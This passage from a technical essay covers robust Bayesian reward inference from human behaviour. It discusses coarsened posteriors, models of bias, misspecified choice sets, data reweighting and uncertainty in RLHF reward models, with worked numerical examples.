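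With α = 0.43, the odds could never exceed 2.6 to 1, however long the record of waiting. An analyst who used this value for everyone would learn almost nothing from people whom the model describes correctly. Estimating the noise level, as Steinhardt and Evans did, has the different advantage of letting the analyst respond to the surprise on day nine. In the simplified version, where the noise level is fixed, the finished paper only lowers the ordinary odds from 43 million to 4.8 million.

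### Errors that repeat

Eight waits count for so much because the model treats each day's error as independent of the others. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people's errors tend to persist. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days in a row. If the analyst knows her reward and cannot revise it, the Boltzmann-rational model still predicts route B for day five with high confidence, because it treats her earlier choices as irrelevant to her next one once her current situation is known.

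Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

Here π is a policy and $J(\pi)$ is its expected total reward. The person draws a policy once and keeps it, so four days on route A are good evidence that she will take it again. The researchers tested the model on people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The model predicted their actions far better than the Boltzmann-rational model did, and about as well as a model trained to imitate people using much more data from the same kitchen. It adapted to a player in less than three minutes of play. The researchers hope that it will also improve reward inference, but the experiment did not test this because they already knew the players' goals.

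The same idea changes the odds for Alice. Suppose she has either a habit of waiting or a habit of working and keeps it for all eight days. The probability that she has the waiting habit is 0.1 if she cares and 0.9 if she does not. Her eight waits then reveal only which habit she has, so the odds against caring are 9 to 1. A coarsened analysis gives the same odds at α = 8/7, where eight days count as one.

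A very low α can therefore be reasonable for someone whose errors repeat perfectly. But coarsening reduces the weight of every observation equally, whether it repeats an old error or provides new evidence. A model of persistent errors discounts the repetitions and can still learn quickly when the person enters an unfamiliar situation.

### A goal on day 100

Steinhardt and Evans describe a worker who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. An analyst who thinks she simply enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time. An analyst who understands her goal could in principle be right every day, but a slight mistake about how she pursues it, such as when she takes a day off, could bring his accuracy below 99%, and the wrong reward would then predict her actions better than the right one.

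Suppose the enjoyment explanation gives her actual behaviour an average probability of 0.99 per day and the goal explanation gives it 0.98. (These are geometric averages, so that multiplying them over the days gives the likelihood.) With 10,000 days of records, covering 100 such projects, the ordinary odds in favour of enjoyment are

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.98}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{101}$$

With α = 100, the records count as 99 days and the odds are about 2.7 to 1. The two explanations call for nearly opposite kinds of help, since a person who enjoys the work would like more of it and a person who only wants the result would like a shortcut. The coarsened posterior leaves the analyst unsure which explanation is right, so his conclusion depends on his prior. If he thought beforehand that wanting the goal was 20 times as likely as enjoying the tedium, he ends up favouring the goal by about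 7 to 1. In the ordinary analysis, no reasonable prior could change the conclusion.

Coarsening works here because the misfit is small. If the worker follows her plan without randomness, the misfit at her true goal is −log 0.98, or 0.02 nats, less than a hundredth of Alice's. An analyst can allow for a misfit this small and still learn from her behaviour. With α = 100, he can reject an explanation that gives her actions an average probability of 0.90, at odds of about 12,500 to 1 in favour of the enjoyment explanation.

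Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a closer look would reveal the worker's goal. For example, a student preparing for an exam does not read at random, so a model that accounts for the exam should predict the details of her reading better. They reply that better theories of a mechanism do not always predict better. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, but for a long time the models that best predicted the next word treated language essentially as a chain of words. The tree structure mattered only in uncommon cases, so accounting for it improved average accuracy only a little.

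Those uncommon cases may matter most for reward inference. Suppose that on one further day the worker is offered a shortcut to her goal, which she would take with probability 0.95 if she wants the goal and 0.01 if she enjoys the work. If she takes it, her choice should multiply the odds that she wants the goal by 95. But a coarsened analysis of all 10,001 days with α = 100 raises each day's likelihood to a power of about 0.01, so her choice multiplies the odds by only 1.05.

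Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions that seem most closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right. An analyst who uses coarsening could follow this advice by giving the shortcut its own ζ. If he treats it as a separate data set with one observation and α = 100, it multiplies the odds by 91. With equal priors and the routine days included, the odds are 33 to 1 in favour of the goal. He should decide which days to treat separately before he sees what she does on them, since otherwise he could choose the weights that produce the answer he expects.

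The revealing days may also be missing from the data. An internet company can record that someone reads course notes most evenings, but is less likely to record her passing the exam and getting an internship. Companies also tend to have short records of many people instead of long records of one person. Neither ordinary nor coarsened inference can make up for a record that stops before day 100.

### Bob's cigarettes

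Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that worked for everyone became available. He may be in denial about the risks, or he may expect to relapse whatever he does. Steinhardt and Evans argue that this does not mean he values smoking, and that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. But the theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour, including what he would do in a wide range of situations that have not occurred.

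Suppose not smoking is better for Bob by 1 unit of reward, and addiction adds 3 to his log-odds of smoking. With β = 1, his log-odds are 2, so he smokes 88% of the time. An analyst who leaves addiction out of the model infers that smoking is 2 units better for him than not smoking. The misfit between Bob's behavior and the model's prediction under his true reward is 0.83 nats, so α would have to be about 1.2 for the expected tolerance to match it. Alice's case has the same problem, and the natural remedy is to include addiction in the model.

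But then the analyst has two explanations that fit equally well. Either Bob values smoking at 2 and is not addicted, or he values it at −1 and has an addiction of strength 3. If both explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, the odds between them stay at their prior value, with or without coarsening, as they did for the two rewards on the slippery floor. The ordinary posterior is then overconfident only if the analyst left out one of the explanations or gave it an unreasonably low prior probability.

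The short essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this situation with physics, where such a tie is harmless because either theory can be used to make predictions. For Bob, the relative probability matters a great deal because an assistant has to decide whether to help him get cigarettes or avoid them.

### Can simplicity separate goals from mistakes?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that Bob's case is an instance of a general problem. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and biases. An analyst can observe only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

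For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy. So even an analyst who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward. A policy's regret under a reward is the gap between the best achievable total and the total the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward that is still possible is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

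In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward depends on a prior over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

In other fields, researchers often get around such results by giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability, a version of Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They show that several absurd explanations of a person are about as simple as any explanation can be. One combines the planner that ignores the reward with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Given a program for the person's policy, each takes only a few extra lines of code.

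Any explanation also has a mirror image. Let −$p$ be the planner that does with a reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then −$p$ and −$R$ produce the same policy as $p$ and $R$, and their program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Under the mirror image of a sensible explanation, Bob hates everything he wants under the sensible one, and he systematically chooses what is worst for him.

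The absurd explanations would do little harm if the sensible one were simpler, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change her mind after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a sensible explanation contains a lot of information that the policy alone does not supply. They also note that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to extract people's preferences from their behaviour.

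Critics of this conjecture argue that a sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour, because the behaviour is complex too. If human brains work by representing goals and looking for ways to reach them, the shortest program for someone's behaviour might do the same. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer, because they have to include that program. The critics also think the same argument would apply to physics, where someone could describe the history of the universe with empty laws of nature and put all the detail into the initial conditions, yet physicists still rely on simplicity when they look for laws.

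Defenders reply that physicists are trying to predict what happens, while dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes doesn't change the predictions. A sensible explanation also has to say which of a person's actions are mistakes, and nobody has found a simple way to derive that from a policy.

The mirror image is harder for the critics to dismiss, because simplicity counts only slightly against it. If each extra bit of program length halves the prior probability and the minus signs add three bits, the sensible explanation is favoured by 8 to 1, and observing more behaviour would not raise those odds.

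Bob might say that he wishes he had never started smoking, but an analyst can use this as evidence about his goals only by assuming something about when people tell the truth about themselves. Speaking is also behaviour, and the analyst can construct a planner under which Bob says this without meaning it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans discuss the possible assumption that people's choices reflect their values better when they have thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options. An analyst could give such choices more weight than hurried ones, but would have to add this assumption separately, because no value of α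 implies it.

### Modelling the bias

Alice's problem is easier than Bob's because a better model of her would solve most of it. In the example with *k* = 1, a person writes the paper at once if *R* is above 3, waits until the last day if *R* is between 2 and 3, and never writes it if *R* is below 2. An analyst who knew this could conclude from Alice's nine days that her *R* is between 2 and 3. If she had been fully rational and written the paper on the first day, he would have learned only that *R* is above 1. Her bias therefore makes her behaviour more informative if he models the bias correctly.

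Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found the same effect in simulations. They altered the standard equation for optimal planning in eight ways to represent biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then inferred rewards from the resulting behaviour. In small random environments with 64 candidate rewards, seven of the eight alterations could make behaviour more informative than optimal planning did. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so her behaviour gave almost no information about which reward she had. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Her behaviour gave about half of the information needed to identify the reward.

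The results were very different when the analyst wrongly took a biased person to be Boltzmann-rational. Chan and colleagues measured error by log loss, minus the logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward. In some cases the log loss was so high that the analyst would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. They illustrate the problem with a short-sighted person in a gridworld who walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for her to take into account. An analyst who assumes she considered both concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

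Coarsening limits this kind of damage. The factor $e^{-\alpha D_r}$ that multiplies the prior in large samples is never more than 1, so the normalizing sum is never more than 1 either, and the probability of the true reward $r^*$ satisfies

$$P(r^* \mid \text{data}) \ge P(r^*)\, e^{-\alpha\delta}$$

The log loss can therefore exceed that of the prior by at most αδ, which is one nat when α = 1/δ. In an ordinary analysis, the excess can approach *n*δ. For someone like Alice, however, this bound only guarantees that the analyst will not do much worse than if he had never watched her.

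A rough model of the bias can achieve more. Chan and colleagues found that an analyst who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even modelling the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting when the person really had a fixed planning horizon, was a clear improvement. Suppose a crude model of procrastination gives "wait" a probability of 0.6 on each of the first eight days if Alice cares and 0.9 if she does not. After eight waits, the ordinary odds against caring are 26 to 1 instead of 43 million to 1. If the model also gives her a 0.9 probability of writing the paper on the last day if she cares and 0.1 if she does not, the odds fall below 3 to 1 when she writes it on day nine. Coarsening also becomes more useful, because the misfit over the first eight days falls from 2.3 nats to 0.5. With α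 = 1/δ, about 2, the odds after eight waits are about 2 to 1, and the analyst no longer has to discard nearly everything he could learn from other people.

Recent research has explicitly modeled several other human limitations. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model drivers who plan as if only some of the objects around them existed. For instance, a driver from a warm region might tend to ignore ice. In one test, they simulated a driver with this bias and tried to explain her routes using standard inverse reinforcement learning, which could add a reward for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount rate. The fitted model was noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly avoided one of two ice patches that she had crossed about equally often. This failure is easier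 to detect than the one in the coffee buyer example, because even the best-fitting reward fits badly.

In a more realistic driving simulator, Banerjee and colleagues recovered three attentional biases from about 12 minutes of driving. The drivers were computer programs, and the analyst already knew their rewards.

Forgetting can also look like a preference. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting her passwords, which an algorithm might interpret as a desire to reset them. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate people who must look at an object in one room, remember it, and then walk to the matching exit. Moderately forgetful people look at the object for longer, and very forgetful people go back to check it again. Their algorithm estimated the rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps, with an average final error of about 0.01 on a scale from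 0 to 1. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and tell very forgetful people where to go. Zhu and colleagues also assumed that the analyst knew the goal and the form that forgetting takes. Their result therefore shows that an analyst who knows a person's reward can learn her bias from her behaviour, but it leaves open whether he can learn both together.

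A model of someone who is still learning needs to change over time. If a learner's average loss in a simple repeated choice shrinks towards zero, Abdel Sadek and colleagues find her best action by assuming that it is her most recent one. This works because her mistakes become rarer. The method would fail for Alice, who might put off every paper in the same way for years.

The strongest evidence from real people concerns how far ahead they plan. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people playing a road-crossing game and 47 playing a highway-overtaking game. They compared a standard method, which assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead, with one that infers a limited planning depth for each situation. On held-out episodes, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 55% to 65%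 in the first game and from 63% to 72% in the second. The inferred planning depth was also related to the players' own reports of anxiety and impulsivity. But the two methods inferred consistent rewards, so the better model of planning did not change the conclusion about what the players wanted. The experiment cannot show whether that conclusion was right, because nobody can observe a player's true reward.

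## Options and considerations missing from the model

An analyst who understands exactly how a person decides can still be wrong about which options the person had, what they cared about or what they knew at the time. These mistakes can produce a far larger misfit than a weak default does.

### Options the person did not have

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a supermarket shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging. She never notices a cheaper pack that contains more peanuts but looks dull. A robot that assumes she compared both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

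If a person picks an option that is not on the robot's list, the robot can tell that the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on some safe behaviour. They sort the less obvious cases by how the robot's list differs from the real one, and by whether the person had access to the best option on either list.

Researchers measured the effect of each kind of error in four simulated gridworlds containing lava and a goal. For each kind, they drew six pairs of lists of possible demonstrations per gridworld, with each pair made up of the simulated person's own list and a wrong one. The person gave the best demonstration on her own list, and the robot interpreted it twice, first using the right list and then the wrong one. Regret is the reward the robot loses by using the wrong list, so a negative number means the error helped.

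| Class | Robot's list compared with the real one | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Extra options | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The harm came mainly from cases where the person lacked the best option, especially B3, where regret once reached 24.7. In B3, everything else on the robot's list can be better than what the person chose. In one example, the person has only two routes, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list also includes shorter routes with less lava, so the robot infers that she prefers longer routes with more lava.

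When the person had the best option, the errors cancelled out. Freedman and colleagues prove that this must happen if she would choose the same thing from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely to occur in either order. Swapping the lists then turns a loss into an equal gain. This holds only on average over many pairs, so a robot with one particular wrong list may still do badly.

They also report that options missing from the robot's model (A1) tended to make it overconfident, while extra options (A2) tended to make it underconfident. This is surprising, because a robot whose model gave the person only one option would learn nothing from seeing her take it, so one would expect missing options to make the robot less confident.

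They advise erring towards a long list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But a long list can also produce B2, as it does with the peanuts. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The extra route caused a regret of 0.67.

### What an extra option does to α

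Freedman and colleagues do not discuss coarsening, so the following calculations are new. Suppose a canteen menu lists curry, soup and a sandwich, worth 2, 1 and 0 to a woman who eats there. The curry always sells out before her break, and she always takes the soup. An analyst who has only the menu gives her choice, at her true reward, the probability

$$P(\text{soup}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{2\beta} + e^{\beta} + 1}$$

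This probability is 0.24 if β = 1 and 0.007 if β = 5. The misfit δ is minus its logarithm, 1.4 or 5 nats, so setting α to 1/δ gives 0.71 or 0.20. With either value, all the lunches she ever eats there would together count for less than one observation.

The table compares her true reward with a rival under which soup is worth 2 and curry 1. It shows the odds in favour of the rival after 20 lunches.

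| Analysis | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full menu | 490 million to 1 | over 10⁴³ to 1 |
| Coarsened, full menu, α = 1/δ | 2 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Ordinary, curry taken off the list | 42 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

Coarsening prevents the absurd odds, but only by discarding nearly everything. At β = 5, correcting the list works better, because the analyst can still learn that she prefers soup to sandwiches while remaining unsure about curry. (At β = 1 the corrected analysis still favours the rival, since someone who never takes the sandwich is more consistent than β = 1 implies, and the analyst mistakes her consistency for a stronger liking for soup.)

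Extra options do not always cost this much. If a person chooses Boltzmann-rationally among the options she has, and the analyst's list adds others, the misfit is exactly

$$\delta = -\log P(\text{an option she had} \mid r^*)$$

where the probability comes from the analyst's model at the true reward $r^*$. With β = 1, an unavailable curry worth 2 produces a misfit of 1.1 nats, and one worth −2 produces 0.04. An analyst can therefore pad the list with bad options at little cost, but not with good ones, which fits the contrast between A2 and B2 in the gridworlds.

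Even a complete list of options can mislead, because the Boltzmann formula counts near-duplicates separately. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. With two similar routes added on the right, the Boltzmann prediction for the left route fell to 23%, but 41% of a second group still took it. The paper proposes dividing each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes there are, which predicts that 47.5% would still go left. The Boltzmann misfit here is about 0.08 nats, and an α of about 12 would allow for it.

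### Considerations the robot does not know about

A robot's model may include all of a person's options but omit one of her reasons for choosing among them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. Its candidate rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the cup's height above the table. If a person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright and the robot has no feature for the cup's angle, a robot using ordinary inference will take the push as evidence about the height she prefers.

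Their remedy is to estimate β along with the reward, separately for each input. If every candidate reward fits a push only at a very low β, the robot probably does not understand the push and should learn little from it. They keep all the reward vectors at the same length, because otherwise a larger reward could make up for a lower β, as it did for the careless jazz listener.

For corrections, they needed an estimate fast enough to use while the arm is moving. The robot compares the actual push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

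$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight the person is assumed to put on saving effort. The estimate is high when someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, because that is efficient. It is low when someone twists the cup upright and lowers it by accident, because they use far more force than the lowering required. The robot converts the estimate into a probability $w$ that it can explain the push, then multiplies its usual change in the feature weights by a factor that depends on $w$ and equals 1 when $w = 1$ and 0 when $w = 0$.

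To make this conversion, the researchers first collected corrections from 12 people. They had told these people what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot could explain. They then tested the method on another 12 people, who corrected either the cup's height or its angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than fixing it (p = 0.001), and in the other half it made no difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task, which is unsurprising, since the robot doesn't learn what a push meant by ignoring it.

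The signal sometimes failed when people gave full demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a consideration missing from the robot's model. From one starting position, no candidate reward explained the movements well, and the estimated β was low. From another, some people's movements also happened to avoid a laptop on the table. The robot had a feature for the laptop, and it became confident that these people wanted to protect the laptop. The researchers warn that such mistakes become more likely as the set of candidate rewards grows, because some candidate will fit almost any single input. Their method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

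Coarsening applies the same power ζ to every input, however misleading that input is. Suppose 90 corrections each favour the right reward by 2 to 1, and ten corrections about a missing feature each favour a wrong one by 1,000 to 1. The ordinary odds are about 800 to 1 for the wrong reward. Coarsening with α = 10 reduces them to about 1.8 to 1 but cannot reverse them. A robot that recognized and ignored the ten misleading corrections would favour the right reward by over 10²⁷ to 1. However, this would not protect it against errors in the other 90, so combining the two methods could be useful.

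Local confidence does not help in the case of the woman in the canteen. She chooses soup every day, which looks like the behaviour of a very reliable person who loves soup, so the estimated β would be high. Coarsening still limits the analyst's confidence.

### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the person knew something missing from the data. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the record omits blood pressure, someone using standard inference would conclude that B is better and that doctors make the wrong choice 25% of the time.

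Suppose the right treatment is worth 5 more than the wrong one. With β = 1, the analyst infers that B is better by 1.1 for everyone, an estimate that reproduces the record exactly. Coarsening would widen the interval around 1.1, but there is no single true value for it to contain, because the true difference is 5 in favour of A for some patients and 5 in favour of B for others.

Benac and colleagues ask how much the reward would have to vary from one patient's record to another for the doctors' decisions to look nearly optimal. They do not try to recover the missing facts. Their algorithm fits one shared reward, holds it fixed, and then adds adjustments to the reward for each record, with a penalty that keeps them small. The average size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing.

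In simulations, the size of the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more information. For an agent that made two turns, it was 1.1 when one hidden fact determined both turns and 2.7 when each turn depended on its own hidden fact. In a simulator of cancer treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as the learner saw fewer features. The method also located the gaps in the model, placing the largest adjustments near the decisions that ordinary inference had predicted badly.

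They then applied it to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The adjustments averaged 5.6 with all the recorded features and 13.7 with only the time. With all the features, the share of decisions that matched the model rose from 63% to 89%, but some improvement was inevitable because the algorithm had fitted its adjustments to those same decisions. The change in the size of the adjustments is better evidence, but it indicates missing information only if the doctors were nearly optimal. The records are equally consistent with doctors who had no further information and were wrong a quarter of the time.

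### Which differences count as small

The power posterior is robust to model errors that are small in KL divergence. This divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, so slight changes to the frequency of every choice add up to very little, but a rare choice can dominate the sum if the model gives it almost no probability.

Total variation distance lacks this sensitivity. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of frequencies,

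$$d_{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p(c) - q(c)|$$

and equals the smallest share of choices one would have to change to turn one set into the other. An analyst who overlooks an option that someone takes 2% of the time has an infinite misfit in KL divergence but may be only 0.02 away in total variation.

Suppose a commuter chooses daily between a fast bus and a slow one. The slow bus takes 5 minutes longer on half of the days and 60 minutes longer on the other half. Each minute saved is worth 0.2 to her, and β = 1. She takes the slow bus on 27% of the 5-minute days and almost never on the 60-minute days. But a colleague sometimes borrows her travel card, so its record shows the slow bus on 4% of the 60-minute days. Those recorded trips fall on 2% of all days.

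Those few trips lower the best-fitting value of a minute from 0.2 to 0.06. The misfit at her true reward is 0.16 nats, about ten times the coffee buyer's, although the tea counter changed four times as many choices. Continuous data show the same sensitivity. *Principles of Bayesian Inference Using General Divergence Criteria* compares several divergences on data in which 99% of the points come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the rest from a much wider one centred elsewhere. That 1% raises the best-fitting standard deviation to 1.22. *Decision-Making Under Model Misspecification* traces the problem to the log-likelihood, which the ordinary posterior uses to score each candidate.

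Miller and Dunson's definition also allows total variation in place of KL divergence. For the commuter, KL divergence with α = 1/δ, about 6.4, leaves the posterior's peak at 0.06, though the density at her true reward, 0.2, is still 44% of the maximum. Total variation, averaged over the two kinds of day, is 0.02 at her true reward and 0.085 at 0.06. With total variation and α = 50, chosen to match an expected distance of 0.02, the posterior peaks at her true reward, where it is about 26 times as high as at 0.06 if the prior is flat. No value of α could move the peak there with KL divergence.

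### Reweighting the data

Total variation is hard to minimize directly in larger problems. Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data*, replace direct minimization with a sequence of easier steps. They start by weighting all observations equally. They then shift up to a share ε of the total weight between observations so that the weighted data fit the model, at its current estimate, as well as possible. They re-estimate the parameters from the weighted data and repeat. For the commuter, with ε = 0.02, the weights on the borrowed-card trips fall almost to zero and the estimate returns to about 0.2.

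The procedure approximately minimizes

$$I_\varepsilon(\theta) = \min_{Q:\; d_{TV}(Q,\,p_o) \le \varepsilon} D(Q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where $p_o$ is the actual distribution of the data. The quantity is zero for every θ whose prediction lies within ε of the data. Dewaskar and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, the coarsened likelihood with a fixed total variation tolerance behaves like $e^{-n I_\varepsilon(\theta)}$ in large samples. The procedure itself returns only one of the parameters within the tolerance, so an analyst who wants a posterior has to do more.

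To choose ε, they try a range of values and look for the point where the best achievable fit stops improving sharply. In a study of small loans to 16,560 Mexican households, this gave ε = 0.005. The procedure gave less weight to the roughly 1% of households with extreme profits, and the estimated effect of the loans became stable. They also tested logistic regression, which has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational model for two options. On simulated data, handwritten digits and spam emails, their method classified new cases more accurately than the alternatives when part of the training data was corrupted. Their theory does not yet cover regression, where each observation has its own distribution.

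Reweighting can correct reward inference if a small minority of choices are very wrong and the rest are enough to show it. The commuter's 5-minute days are enough, because they are incompatible with a value of 0.06. The coffee buyer's purchases all fit the wrong reward, so the search for ε would settle at zero and leave every weight unchanged.

Reweighting doesn't help with the woman in the canteen either. At her true reward, the total variation distance is 0.76 for β = 1 and 0.99 for β = 5, so the analyst would have to treat most of her lunches as corrupted. Reweighting can only change how much each choice she made counts, and she never chose curry. One of Dewaskar and colleagues' convergence theorems also assumes that every outcome the model allows occurs in the data, and an unavailable option violates this assumption.

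Reweighting can even remove the best evidence of a person's goal. Suppose a worker spends 99 days on a dull task, then takes a shortcut on the one day she is offered it. That choice might reveal her goal, but to an analyst who thinks she enjoys the task, it looks like an anomaly, and a tolerance of 1% would let him ignore it. He has to decide whether a rare, surprising choice is an error or evidence of her goal, because total variation treats both the same way.

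## Reward models trained on preference comparisons

Training a language model usually includes reward inference. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

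The reward model's scores are based on the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the coffee buyer's formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$, with β = 1 and Δ = $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. The Bradley–Terry model treats all the annotators as one person who makes random errors of a fixed size and has no habits unrelated to the reward. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) called this picture of people "completely wrong", though sometimes useful.

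Reward models are trained on so many comparisons that even a tiny misfit can make ordinary Bayesian inference nearly certain of a wrong reward. In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) compared methods for estimating reward uncertainty by training on sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and some of their networks had already learned from 26 million. If the true reward's misfit is 0.001 nats per comparison and some wrong reward reproduces the labels exactly, 273,000 comparisons give odds of about 10¹¹⁸ to 1 against the true reward. A wrong reward that fits is also easy to find, because a large network can represent almost any pattern in text, including patterns that come from the annotators' habits.

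### What the training recovers

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, Bradley–Terry training with enough data finds the best-fitting reward, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data.

The paper also gives an exact condition for the formula to fit. The odds that $y$ beats $y'$ must equal $h(y)/h(y')$ for some positive function $h$. This is guaranteed if the winning and losing answers to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The learned reward is then

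$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

Developers can create such data on purpose by taking every winner from a "good" generator and every loser from a "bad" one. Suppose the good generator writes long answers 80% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time. Long answers get a reward of log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 and short ones log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10, a gap of 1.8, even if no reader cares about length. The formula fits these data perfectly, so a test of fit would not reveal the problem.

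### Estimating the uncertainty of a reward

A standard reward model returns a single score with no margin of error. Developers most often add one by training an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and using the standard deviation of their scores as the uncertainty. To save computation, the members often share one large network and differ only in a small part added to it. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two members could agree on every comparison and still differ by a constant, which would look like uncertainty. Yang and colleagues prevent this with a training term that keeps each member's scores centred near zero.

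A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features $z$, and its final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum, $w^\top z$. The developer holds everything before the final layer fixed, gives the weights $w$ a normal prior with precision λ (precision is one divided by the variance), and approximates the posterior by a normal distribution centred at its peak. Its precision matrix is

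$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\, u_i u_i^\top$$

where $u_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$ and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first one wins. Each comparison adds precision only in the direction in which its two answers differ.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies this to a final layer of about 512 weights after ordinary training, and uses the result to choose which comparisons to request next. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the features and the weights as random, to allow for ambiguity in the preferences themselves.

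Subspace methods let the whole network vary, but only along a few directions. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train a network briefly, find the main directions in which its parameters moved, and keep a normal distribution over positions along those directions. A Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements, updates the distribution after each comparison. On simulated control tasks, their method predicted preferences with calibration as good as or better than that of four other Bayesian methods, and ran much faster. (As with the coin, coarsening such a filter by applying a power after every comparison would lose nearly all the protection.)

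Yang and colleagues found that a Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but fell behind an ensemble on the smallest data set. The network's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model.

### Pessimistic rewards

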